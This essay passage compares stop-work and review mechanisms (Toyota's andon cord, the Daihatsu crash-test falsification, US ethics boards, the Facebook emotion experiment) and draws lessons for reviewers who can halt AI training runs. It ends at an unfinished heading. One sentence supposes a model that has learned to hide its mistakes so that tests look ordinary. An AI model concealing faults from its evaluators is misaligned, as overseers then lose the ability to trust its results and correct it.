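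A crew member has reasons both to stop an unsafe job and to continue it. An explosion could kill her, which gives her a stronger reason to stop than any office reviewer has. But she also wants to finish the job, she has to eat with the people she delays, and she may have spent the past hour convincing herself that the plan is sound. The men on the Deepwater Horizon had strong reasons to want a safe well, but they still accepted the bladder effect. Someone whose only task was to decide whether the test had passed would have found it easier to insist that two connected pipes cannot show different pressures.

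Such a person would have needed to be on the rig that evening, with access to both gauges and enough knowledge of wells to reject an experienced supervisor's theory. She would also have needed a different kind of protection. Crew members can act together, and the United Steelworkers advise them to, because an employer is less likely to retaliate against a group. A small team of reviewers that halts the work of a much larger research team has few natural allies at work. It also has no other crew to hand the job to, so each refusal delays the researchers, who have only the reviewers to blame.

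## Toyota's andon system and its copies at other carmakers

A Toyota assembly line worker who finds a fault has no other crew to pass it to, so she pulls a cord to call her team leader for help. Other carmakers have installed similar cords, but workers at some of their plants rarely pull them.

### What happens after a pull

Many people believe that any Toyota worker can halt the whole factory at once. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* explains what really happens, following a handbook co-written by Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who studies Toyota:

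1. The worker pulls the cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light.
2. The line keeps moving while the team leader comes to her station.
3. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light returns to green and the line never stops.
4. If they don't, the line stops when it reaches a fixed position, the point where one work cycle ends and the next begins.

Most pulls end at the third step. When the line stops, only one segment stops at first. Small buffers of cars between the segments, worth about ten minutes of work at most, let the neighbouring segments keep running. The line stops at a fixed position, so everyone is between tasks. A worker interrupted halfway through tightening a bolt might forget to finish it.

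Suppose a worker pulls the cord 35 seconds into a 60-second cycle because a seatbelt bolt won't go in. The leader arrives 10 seconds later and they fix it in 12, so the second pull comes at 57 seconds and the line keeps moving. If the repair takes 30 seconds instead, it ends at 75 seconds, and the line has been stopped for 15. In *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) report a 60-second cycle for cars and a 96-second cycle for trucks at a California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors. On the truck line, the slower repair would have finished 21 seconds before the end of the cycle.

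A pull on the andon cord gives the team leader a chance to solve the problem before the line stops, whereas the offshore crews' stop-work authority halts a job immediately. The leader could cancel the call without fixing anything, so the worker still depends on the leader's good faith.

### 2,000 pulls a week and two

The best-known evidence about andon is a comparison in *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007). According to the report, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. Schifferes blamed Ford's low number on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Writers on management still repeat the comparison, but the report gives no source for either number. It also doesn't say who counted the pulls or whether the counts covered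 a whole plant.

Tierney's *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, a Detroit News article from a few years earlier, reported a much higher count for Georgetown: 2,500 pulls per shift. At two shifts a day, five days a week, that is 25,000 a week, more than twelve times the BBC's number. The plant built about 440,000 cars a year, so the BBC's count implies roughly one pull for every four cars, and Tierney's implies roughly three pulls per car. Both rates are believable. The BBC's number may have covered only part of the plant, or only the pulls that stopped the line. The two counts would nearly agree if the BBC's "week" was a mistake for "shift". Neither article gives enough detail to explain the difference.

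Tierney also reported that the line stopped for a total of 6 to 8 minutes per shift. That averages less than a fifth of a second for each of the 2,500 pulls. If a typical stop lasted 15 seconds, about one pull in a hundred stopped the line.

This means workers can call for help constantly on a line that rarely stops, which helps reconcile the Georgetown numbers with a description of Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Kaizen Institute's *GM Toyota a contrast* (2016), which draws on the 1990 book *The Machine That Changed the World*, describes Takaoka as a plant where any worker could stop the line but it almost never stopped. At General Motors, only senior managers could stop the line for reasons other than safety, yet it often stopped because machines broke down or parts came late.

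Even if the BBC's Georgetown count is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap with Dearborn is too large for defects alone to explain. Dearborn had only recently opened and would normally have had more problems than Georgetown, which had been running for almost twenty years. Dearborn's workers were very probably letting faults pass that Georgetown's would have reported. But a comparison of two plants can't show why, because they also differed in their vehicles, training, unions and how long workers had used the cord. It also can't show how many more good cars the extra pulls produced. That would require counting the defects that inspectors and customers found later.

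Liker knew more about Dearborn, and Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* gives his account. Ford worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who had no line job and could answer andon pulls. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare the plant with Kentucky Truck, which built similar trucks without such leaders. If the leaders didn't prove their value, Ford would abolish the role. Liker thought mistrust was only part of the explanation. He believed the approach would have worked with more time, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

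The finance department's test was hard for the team leaders to pass because their wages appeared in the accounts every month, while part of their benefit came from preventing warranty claims, which did not appear there.

General Motors made a different mistake at its plant in Oshawa, Canada. A supervisor told Tierney that the plant used to get 17 pulls a day and was now aiming for six. The easiest way to meet such a target is to stop reporting faults, though fewer pulls could also mean fewer faults. Georgetown's manager, by contrast, considered it a problem if his line ran 100% of the time.

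### What General Motors could and couldn't copy

The California plant, called NUMMI, comes close to an experiment. General Motors had closed its Fremont factory in 1982, after years of poor quality and bitter labour relations. Toyota reopened it with General Motors in 1984 and ran its daily operations. Almost all (99%) of the first production workers had worked at the old factory, and the building had changed little apart from a new stamping plant.

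Toyota's managers argued about whether to install the andon cord. "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest," one of them later told Adler and colleagues. They installed it anyway, and within two years the plant was almost twice as productive as the old factory in its best years and had the highest quality of any American car plant. Absenteeism fell from over 20% to under 3%.

So American workers with a history of conflict could use the cord well. The results don't isolate the cord's effect, because Toyota changed almost everything else at the same time. New production workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, compared with perhaps 40 hours in the first year at a typical American plant. Many also had good reason to want the new plant to succeed, because they had just lived through a closure, and those who had found other work had taken pay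 cuts averaging about 40%.

NUMMI also promised to cut managers' pay and bring contracted work back in-house before it laid anyone off. Many workers doubted this promise until sales fell in 1987 and 1988 and the plant ran below 65% of capacity. The company laid nobody off. It sent workers to classes, had them take over maintenance from contractors and put some to work planning production of the next model. Workers now had evidence that they wouldn't lose their jobs for pointing out a problem or a way to do a job with fewer people.

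General Motors had full access to all of this. In *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, Helper and Henderson (2014) repeat Liker's story of a manager whose superiors told him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. He knew he couldn't photograph trust between the union and management. The company's plant in Van Nuys, California, adopted parts of the system but improved much less, and General Motors soon closed it.

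Helper and Henderson explain the failure with the idea of a relational contract, an agreement that nobody can fully write down or enforce in court, and that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. No rulebook can list every fault that justifies pulling the cord, so managers have to trust workers not to pull it for a break. Workers have to trust managers not to punish them for pulling it or use their suggestions to cut jobs. In 1984, while General Motors was asking its union to accept teamwork and joint problem-solving, a leaked internal memo suggested that the company planned to use the new contract to reduce its workforce, which gave workers reason to hesitate before helping.

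According to Helper and Henderson, stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. At that rate, Georgetown's 6 to 8 minutes of stoppage per shift would cost $60,000 to $80,000, but only about $30 per pull. A manager can easily thank a worker for a $30 false alarm. If every pull stopped the line for ten minutes, each would cost $100,000, and Toyota would probably have had to decide who was allowed to pull the cord.

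General Motors did successfully copy the approach in some places. Mark Graban was a young engineer at its engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the 1990s. A machinist there told him that management made him keep the line running when he wanted to stop it for quality checks. In his Lean Blog post *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message*, Graban recalls that a new manager trained at NUMMI then told 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Within a few years the plant rose from among the worst to the top quarter. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests that a plant can adopt the approach despite its history.

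### When the team leader is filling in

Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, had a rule that the people who support a line should go to it when the light flashes. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* takes the rule from a book by Takehiko Harada, who also warned against giving team leaders routine production work just because no light was flashing. He wanted them to use quiet periods to investigate what had caused the earlier calls.

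A leader without a line job can look idle, so managers may be tempted to cut the role. Suppose she takes over a station with a 60-second cycle and can leave it only when she finishes a car. When a worker calls her, she will have an average of 30 seconds of work left. The worker with the seatbelt bolt had 25 seconds, so even that quick repair would now stop the line. Workers would still have the right to pull the cord, but they would learn that pulling it brings a stoppage instead of help. Managers would see more stoppages and might blame the workers.

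This seems to have happened at a West Virginia plant of Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled at the time. In an anonymous 2019 review, a logistics employee wrote that team leads were usually covering a position to keep the line running and weren't really available to lead. Graban of Lean Blog found the review in 2026, along with about sixty reviews of three Ford sites. One Ford worker wrote in June 2026 that people would "do whatever to keep that line running." Graban says such a small and unsystematic sample establishes nothing about how the plants operate, and the case against Hino rests on one employee's complaint.

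NUMMI's team leaders also replaced absent workers, according to Adler and colleagues, so even a successful plant didn't keep them entirely free to help. Absence was below 3%, so they probably didn't fill in often. Plants with chronic staff shortages, where workers most need help, would need their team leaders on the line every day.

### Falsified safety tests at Daihatsu

Toyota has wholly owned Daihatsu, which makes small cars, since 2016. Before Daihatsu can sell a model, the authorities must certify it, partly on evidence that the car passes crash tests. Government inspectors watch some of these tests, and Daihatsu runs others itself and submits the results. In April 2023, after an insider reported the company to an outside body, Daihatsu admitted cheating on a side-impact test. It then appointed a committee of two lawyers and a former transport official to investigate.

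In *調査報告書（概要版）*, their summary of the findings, 貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山 (2023) counted 174 further cases, the oldest from 1989. In 143 of them, staff had put false information in the test reports. In another 28 they had tampered with the car or the equipment, and in three they had manipulated the original data. For one test, staff set off the airbags with a timer because the control unit meant to detect the crash didn't exist yet. In a case Daihatsu had already disclosed, they submitted results from the left side of a car as results from the right because they had neither the time nor a vehicle for another test.

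The side-impact cheating was more deliberate. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. According to the Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee's full report, *調査報告書* (2023), an employee put normal linings back in before an inspector examined the car, after hearing that someone had reported the notches. He then cut notches into the replacement linings before the test the next day.

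Most of the cars appear to have been safe. In its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), Toyota said later checks had found one possible breach of the safety rules, over whether doors would unlock after a side collision, and that it knew of no related accidents. Japan's transport ministry, in *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024), confirmed 156 violations in 46 models. It began to revoke the approval of three models and told Daihatsu to recall two others that might not meet the standards. The staff had mostly cheated to save time on tests they expected the cars to pass, but they could not have known in every case that the cars would pass.

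The committee blamed the schedule above all. Daihatsu had developed a car unusually quickly in 2011, and managers then wanted each new model sooner. They planned on every stage going right. Certification came last, so delays in design and engineering left less time for it. To save money, the company also provided few cars for crash tests. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* reported that the committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, summed up the attitude for reporters as "No failure can be forgiven".

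Almost everyone in the departments concerned answered the committee's survey, and 80% named tight schedules as a cause, while only 35% named individual attitudes to compliance. Employees have an obvious interest in blaming the schedule rather than their colleagues, but the known cases also became more frequent from 2014, as development sped up. That increase is only suggestive, because records from earlier years may have been harder to find.

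### Why the habit of stopping didn't reach development

Daihatsu engineers who said that a test couldn't be ready on time were treated very differently from Toyota workers who pull the cord. Employees told the Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee that managers would reply "So?" or ask why they had failed and whether they would still meet the deadline. Several said that anyone who raised a problem had to write extra explanations while nobody took over their ordinary work. Managers rarely knew enough about testing to help. The committee found almost no sign that managers had ordered the cheating or knowingly allowed it, but they had left their staff to solve the problem alone.

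Pulling the andon cord also causes only a limited delay, because a line can stop for 15 seconds without changing the delivery date. At Daihatsu, a failed crash test could delay the launch, and only top executives could change the launch date. In 2020 and 2021, after errors in certification documents, staff told the executives that a full solution needed a longer development schedule, and received two more weeks.

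Daihatsu's certification office could have stopped bad applications, and the committee said it should have sent faulty documents back and demanded new tests. But the office belonged to the development division and looked for ways to get cars through certification, and the company had been cutting the office's staff since about 2011. For many crash tests, the safety department ran the test, wrote the laboratory report and prepared the certification document. Nobody routinely compared the report with the certification document. When the two were compared in 2023, the comparison quickly exposed left-side results that staff had passed off as right-side ones.

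Part of the trouble may have come from the Daihatsu executives' belief that if each department did its own stage perfectly, the whole process would run well. They tended to see separate checks as a waste of money. That idea works well on an assembly line, where the worker at the next station can often see a missing bolt, but the next person to handle a test report sees only a number.

The committee didn't study Daihatsu's assembly lines, so its findings can't show whether workers there stopped work more readily than the engineers did. Toyota's habits may also never have taken hold at Daihatsu, which was cheating long before Toyota fully owned it. Toyota said it regretted that its growing orders for small cars might have burdened Daihatsu without Toyota noticing. In *Daihatsu's Next President* (2024), published in Toyota's own magazine, Toyota Times, Toyota's president admitted that he hadn't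 spent enough time listening to people where the work was done.

IET EngX's *Toyota unit reveals it faked emissions data for 20 years* reports that an inquiry at Hino similarly blamed strict targets and a workplace where engineers didn't feel able to challenge their superiors. Two scandals in one corporate group make it harder to dismiss Daihatsu as an oddity. They also show that Toyota, though famous for stopping its lines, can't count on its subsidiaries' engineers to speak up.

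In June 2023 Daihatsu moved the certification office into a new quality division and separated the people who develop a car's safety performance from those who evaluate it. The committee approved but warned that everyone might keep cooperating to pass the tests as before, despite the new organisation chart. It recommended separate reporting lines and workplaces, and suggested unannounced checks. It also worried that a more distant office would lose touch with the engineers it advised, and wanted it staffed with people who knew the test floor well. A paired review team would face the same tension between independence and closeness to the work. Toyota took over supervision of certification in 2024, AP reported.

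### An AI training run is not an assembly line

Training a large AI model is more like Daihatsu's crash tests than like fitting seatbelts. A line worker on a 60-second cycle sees about 480 cars in an eight-hour shift and soon learns what a normal one looks like. A safety reviewer might see a few large training runs a year, each using a new method or a bigger model. The line worker can also see whether a bolt is in, while a model that has learned to hide its mistakes may produce ordinary test results.

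Stops in AI training are also much longer than those on Toyota's line. The minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, six weeks, equals about 240,000 stops of 15 seconds. Developers can pause a run without losing completed work because they regularly save copies of the model, which could serve as fixed positions. But the processors would stand idle unless the company had other work for them. Toyota's managers could let workers practise on thousands of false alarms that each cost little, while an AI reviewer might make one expensive false stop and be criticized for it for years.

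AI research teams could copy the call for help more easily than the quick stop. A reviewer who saw a strange result could summon a researcher at once, and the run would stop at the next save only if the researcher hadn't explained the result by then. The team would need a researcher who was free to come and processors for extra tests. Some questions would still take weeks to answer. If the schedule had no room for that, the researchers would be in much the same position as Daihatsu's test staff, with a launch date they couldn't move and a result they were expected to produce.

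## Ethics boards that can refuse research on people

Before medical researchers in the United States can begin most studies on people, an institutional review board has to approve their plan, called a protocol. Researchers have to allow time for this review, and the board may reject the plan. Congress first required such boards in 1974, according to the Government Accountability Office report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Two years earlier, a newspaper article had revealed that a government study at Tuskegee was still not offering penicillin to Black men with syphilis, decades after the drug became the standard treatment.

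Ethics board members judge other people's research, which cannot proceed until they approve it. They therefore resemble a paired review team more closely than oil crews or assembly workers do.

### A veto that officials can't override

The main federal rules for these boards are known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other departments and agencies apply some version of it to research they carry out or pay for. Three sections, as they appear in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), make the veto binding:

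- Section 46.109 lets a board approve a protocol, require changes to it or disapprove it. A board that disapproves must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.
- Section 46.112 lets the institution's officials reject a study that the board has approved. They may not approve one that the board hasn't.
- Section 46.113 lets a board suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to its subjects.

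A university president can't overrule an ethics board's refusal to approve a study. On an offshore platform, by contrast, the person with ultimate work authority can restart a job minutes after a deckhand stops it. The researcher can argue, revise the protocol and submit it again, but only the board can approve the study. If the board does nothing, the study can't begin.

The board usually decides when a suspension ends, too. UTHealth Houston's *Termination of approval* requires researchers to ask in writing to resume a study that the university's board suspended over a risk. The full board considers the request at its next meeting and may reinstate the study, add restrictions or continue the suspension. Staff or a single reviewer can handle suspensions unrelated to risk.

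The Common Rule gives less protection to the people who hold the veto. A board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one nonscientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It must have enough staff and somewhere to meet, and members may not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. But the rule does not stop a university from replacing a member who objects too often.

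### One protocol from submission to decision

Suppose a university psychiatrist wants to test an unapproved sleeping drug on 60 volunteers. She sends the ethics board her protocol and consent form. Because the drug is unapproved, her study goes to the full board. An anonymous survey would probably be exempt from review, and one experienced member can review many minimal-risk studies alone. Minimal risk means no more risk than people meet in daily life or a routine check-up.

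A single reviewer can approve a low-risk study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it, and only after a meeting.

At the meeting, the board must decide whether the psychiatrist has minimised the risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the possible benefits. It also checks that she will choose volunteers fairly, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug and device studies regardless of who pays for them, requires the same majority, according to eCFR. On the smallest legal board, three members make a quorum and two of them can approve a study. The outside member doesn't have to attend, so both votes may come from the psychiatrist's university.

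Say the board notices that the consent form doesn't mention drowsiness the next morning. It tells the researcher to add a warning and pay for taxis home. Once she has done so, it approves the study in writing and she can start recruiting. She must get the board's agreement before changing the study, unless the change removes an immediate danger, and the board reviews the study again at least once a year.

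The board may also send someone to watch how a researcher obtains consent. In practice, it may depend heavily on what she reports. Of the 11 organisations GAO examined, ten visited research sites, or had their institutions do so, when they had a specific concern, but only six did so routinely.

### How often boards refuse

In 1969, in the first known survey of its kind, researchers interviewed one person at each of 300 biomedical boards. 34% of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises this survey and several later ones, but warns that there was too little information to judge their quality. The later surveys found that boards were much more active but still hardly ever refused a project.

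| What researchers counted | Approved as submitted | Changed, questioned or deferred | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies at 61 institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | Not given separately |
| 168 new protocols at one hospital board, published 1984 | 28% | 72% | 0 |
| 181 political science protocols, published 1987 | 88% | 12% | 0 |

The hospital board deferred 13 protocols. Researchers revised and resubmitted nine, which the board approved, and dropped the other four. Those four, about 2% of all protocols, may have been effectively refusals, but a count of formal refusals would not include them.

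Required changes suggest that somebody read the protocol, but they don't prove that the study became safer. In the 1974–75 survey, boards most often changed consent forms and procedures. The survey researchers scored the forms before and after review and found no significant difference in readability or completeness.

The same survey found that people tended to think less well of boards that often requested information or changes. Even without threats, then, members who want their colleagues' goodwill have a reason to ask for less.

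Newer national figures are hard to find. Boards tell a federal registry roughly how many protocols they review, but they don't have to report how many they refuse. Nine of the 11 organisations in GAO's sample collected performance data, which mostly covered volume, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules.

### Different answers to the same study

Goldman and Katz tested boards more directly in 1982. They sent three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most boards objected to the consent forms, but they disagreed about what was wrong with them.

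The chair of one of those boards disputed the conclusions. He said that boards didn't need more regulation to make them consistent, and that judging a study's scientific design wasn't part of their job. The second objection has some force, because a board that leaves design to others hasn't failed by ignoring it. But a board can't compare risks with benefits if it ignores whether the study will work, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without teaching anyone much.

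*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an effort to get one observational study approved at 43 clinics for veterans. Thirty-one sites required a full review, ten used the quicker procedure, one exempted the study, and one refused it as too risky. At least some of these boards had to be wrong, since the study was essentially the same everywhere.

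Disagreement alone doesn't show whether boards are too strict or too lenient. To look for studies that should have been stopped, an advisory committee on human radiation experiments reread 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Its reviewers had serious ethical concerns about 14% of them, all of which carried more than minimal risk. Two thirds of the protocols involved radiation, so the percentage may not hold for research in general. The reviewers also had only documents, so they could judge whether a consent form was misleading but not whether anyone had been harmed.

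### The fake device that one board approved

GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes a harder test that the agency's investigators ran in 2008 and 2009. They invented a medical device company, a researcher and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product resembled several devices that the FDA lists as posing a significant risk. The investigators forged the researcher's medical licence and résumé, wrote a deliberately vague protocol, and sent the protocol by email and fax to three real boards, all companies independent of any research institution.

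The first board asked for minor edits and approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and nobody there checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of it.

The second board noticed that the protocol mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. The investigators couldn't answer either board's questions and gave up. An employee of the second board later called the protocol "junk". The third board had voted unanimously to reject it, and one of its members called it the riskiest thing they had seen there.

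All three boards had the same power and received much the same story. The two that stopped the device asked for evidence that a fake company couldn't easily produce. The first board took the company's word, so its veto gave little protection in this case. That board later agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and then closed.

Three boards are too few to show how often this happens, and the investigators chose boards with relatively light paperwork. The investigators also used fraud, which most researchers don't. But a board that never checks claims will miss honest mistakes too.

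The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox for an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. Because the trials were privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates, the fake board could have approved the site without registering with anyone. HHS registered the board anyway and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, whose paperwork would have let the company apply for federal research money.

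### Commercial boards and the choice among them

The fake company approached three boards and needed only one to agree. Inconsistency between boards matters much more when applicants can choose who reviews them. If one board in ten would approve a certain dangerous protocol, a sponsor who tries five boards, none of which knows about the others, has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one that will.

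More drug research now goes to boards for hire, which GAO calls independent because they don't belong to organisations that conduct or sponsor research. They made up only 2% of American boards in 2021, but GAO found that their share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of that share, or roughly 44% of all the research in the data. The pandemic disrupted work at universities and hospitals, which may have exaggerated the latest figures.

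Federal policy encouraged the shift. Traditionally, each site in a multi-site trial had its own board review the protocol. Since 2020, most federally funded multi-site studies have had to use a single board for all their American sites. This avoids much repeated work and the contradictory demands that Green and colleagues encountered, but it also leaves fewer chances to notice a flaw.

Independent boards lack financial independence in the sense used earlier for NASA's software reviewers, because they earn fees from the studies they review. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a protocol quickly to please a client. In-house university boards face this pressure too, because universities also earn money from research. Commercial boards may have some advantages. They can pay their members, hire trained staff and meet several times a week, while university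 boards rely heavily on unpaid professors who have other work to do.

Some boards try to keep financial interests from influencing their decisions. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred people on the business side from serving as members, and four of the five boards attached to institutions barred people who raise research funds. These are sensible precautions, although some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

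Individual members have conflicts of interest as well. GAO cites a 2015 study of board members at academic institutions, in which 25% of those who admitted having a conflict had voted on a protocol it affected. The Common Rule forbids such votes.

### Few inspections and no measure of success

Two federal agencies inspect the boards. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the department supports, and the FDA covers research on the products it regulates. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP completed about seven inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 230 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations whose boards it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, enough to reach about 13% of the organisations it oversees.

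OHRP's inspections were rare but more thorough than the FDA's. Its teams read 30 to 50 studies and attended board meetings, whereas the FDA's inspectors looked at no more than three protocols. OHRP found that boards had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of all its inspections and 7% of those at independent boards. Closer inspection probably does find more problems, but the gap doesn't prove that the FDA missed any, because the two agencies classify problems differently.

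Even a good inspection mostly shows whether a board followed procedure, and a board could do that and still approve a bad study. The FDA's warning letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures.

GAO found that neither agency had examined how well boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending it since 1998. No validated measure of that protection exists. Injuries to subjects aren't a sufficient measure, because careful researchers may keep people safe under a careless board, and an approved study can go wrong through bad luck. GAO listed some alternatives, including surveys of participants, audits by members of other boards and mock protocols with known flaws. Mock protocols seem the most promising because the tester knows what the board ought to find, as GAO did with its fake device. The test would also need to include some safe studies, because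 otherwise a board could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations. Officials consulted an advisory committee and held a public meeting on four ways to measure effectiveness. GAO then marked the recommendation about measurement as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new measure.

In 2024 the FDA found that independent ethics boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency can manage.

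### Cuts to federal oversight in 2025 and 2026

On March 31, 2025, HHS ended the advisory committee that OHRP had consulted about effectiveness, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee*. HHS also dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had just arranged for another department to fund someone to study provisions of the Common Rule.

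The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had counted about 21 employees at the Office for Human Research Protections, three or four of them working on compliance. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote that the office was down to about ten, a quarter of full staffing. A press secretary for the Department of Health and Human Services said the office "remains fully engaged and capable", according to Puresource News. But in December 2025 the department told GAO that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections and the registry of boards.

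A single serious case can occupy such an office for a long time. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found problems well beyond that study, including failures in how the institute's board reviewed proposals. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, OHRP's former head of compliance recalled that the case took up well over half of her division's effort.

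HHS may also reduce how much research boards review. In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) described an official notice of a planned change to the Common Rule. The administration argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), an activist newsletter, warned that the change would create more exceptions to board review. Both accounts come from opponents, and the final rule could differ. If they are right, boards would keep their veto, but over a smaller share of research.

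### How Facebook's experiment fell outside the rules

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between users. It showed some people fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer containing negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one less in every thousand.

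Nobody had asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper relied on the general data policy that people accept when they open an account. Many were angry when they found out and wanted to know which ethics board had allowed the study.

No board had reviewed the experiment in full. Kramer worked for Facebook, a private company that was not testing a drug or using federal money, so the federal rules didn't apply to it. Guillory and Hancock had worked on the project at Cornell University, whose board decided that no review was necessary. The board concluded that they were not themselves conducting research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment and they had seen only the results.

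That reasoning may have been correct under the rules, but the published paper credits all three with designing the research. The part of the project that affected people took place at the company, where no board had authority. The university's part looked harmless because someone else had run the experiment. As a result, no board had the chance to refuse it, and nobody had to conceal anything for that to happen.

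The journal's editor later published a statement of concern. The editor accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but noted that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent or with letting people opt out.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, argued at the time that a board could properly have approved the study without full consent, because the risk was low and Facebook constantly adjusts its feeds anyway. She may well have been right. But a board could also have told Facebook to leave out teenagers or inform people afterward, and either change would have been easy for the company to make.

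An AI company could do the same without bad intent. If its review team covers "research" and a product group tests a new agent on customers, the reviewers may never hear of the test. They may also miss an experiment that the company's researchers help design but a partner runs. A review team's remit has to depend on what the experiment does, regardless of who runs it or what they call it.

### The complaint that boards delay useful work

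Many researchers worry more about the research that boards delay than about the problems they miss. The legal scholar Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system does more harm than good.

A 2019 study that GAO cites measured how long 263 boards took to approve protocols that needed a full review. The average ranged from 25 days at government boards to 44 days at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks and two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks.

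Before single-board review, studies at many sites could have a much harder time getting approval. Green and colleagues waited between 52 and 798 days for approval at each clinic, and their staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. Most of the revisions the boards requested were to the wording of the consent form. This was one study, and they may have written about it because it went so badly, but their record of the hours is more useful than a general complaint about red tape.

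Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a trial leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year. If a 44-day review delays that treatment by 44 days, about 120 people die who might have lived. Most trials don't lead to such a treatment. If one in ten did, the expected loss would be about 12 lives per trial. It would be smaller if the researchers spent those weeks on other preparations they had to finish anyway. A board could still justify the delay by preventing enough harm, but nobody has measured how much harm boards prevent.

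The other complaint is that boards go beyond their remit. Articles that GAO reviewed suggest university boards are slow partly because they try to improve a study's design instead of just asking whether it will hurt anyone. In the 1974–75 survey, 49% of behavioural and social researchers thought that boards made judgments they weren't qualified to make, at least to some extent. Only 21% of board members from those fields agreed. National Academies staff looked at 47 universities' websites in 2002 and 2003 and found that 9% of the universities allowed no exemptions from review, although federal rules permit them.

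Defenders can point to other answers from the same surveys. In the 1970s, between 96% and 99% of researchers and board members thought that review had protected people at least to some extent. More than half of the behavioural and social researchers, and 69% of the biomedical ones, thought that it had improved the science. In the 1987 study of political science departments, only three of 29 reported significant problems with their boards. These are opinions, and board members have an interest in believing that their work matters, but the researchers had less reason to overrate the boards.

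Much of the delay also has little to do with the veto. A board of unpaid professors that meets once a month will be slow even if it approves everything. Paying members and holding more meetings would shorten the wait without weakening the board's power to refuse. The Common Rule's latest revision instead exempted more kinds of low-risk research and dropped yearly reviews for many minimal-risk studies. Speed alone is a poor goal, though, as the fake board's advertisements showed.

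Under the Common Rule, a board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. The rule lets a board refuse a study that would endanger its volunteers, but gives it no grounds to refuse one because the results might harm other people.

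## Stanford's hold on AI research grants

In 2020 Stanford University set up a panel, now called the Ethics and Society Review, to consider the harms to society that ethics boards must leave aside. The panel influences research through grant funding and has no authority over experiments. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) runs grant competitions for the university's researchers and doesn't release a grant until the researchers have worked through their project's risks with the panel.

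### Why AI projects escaped review

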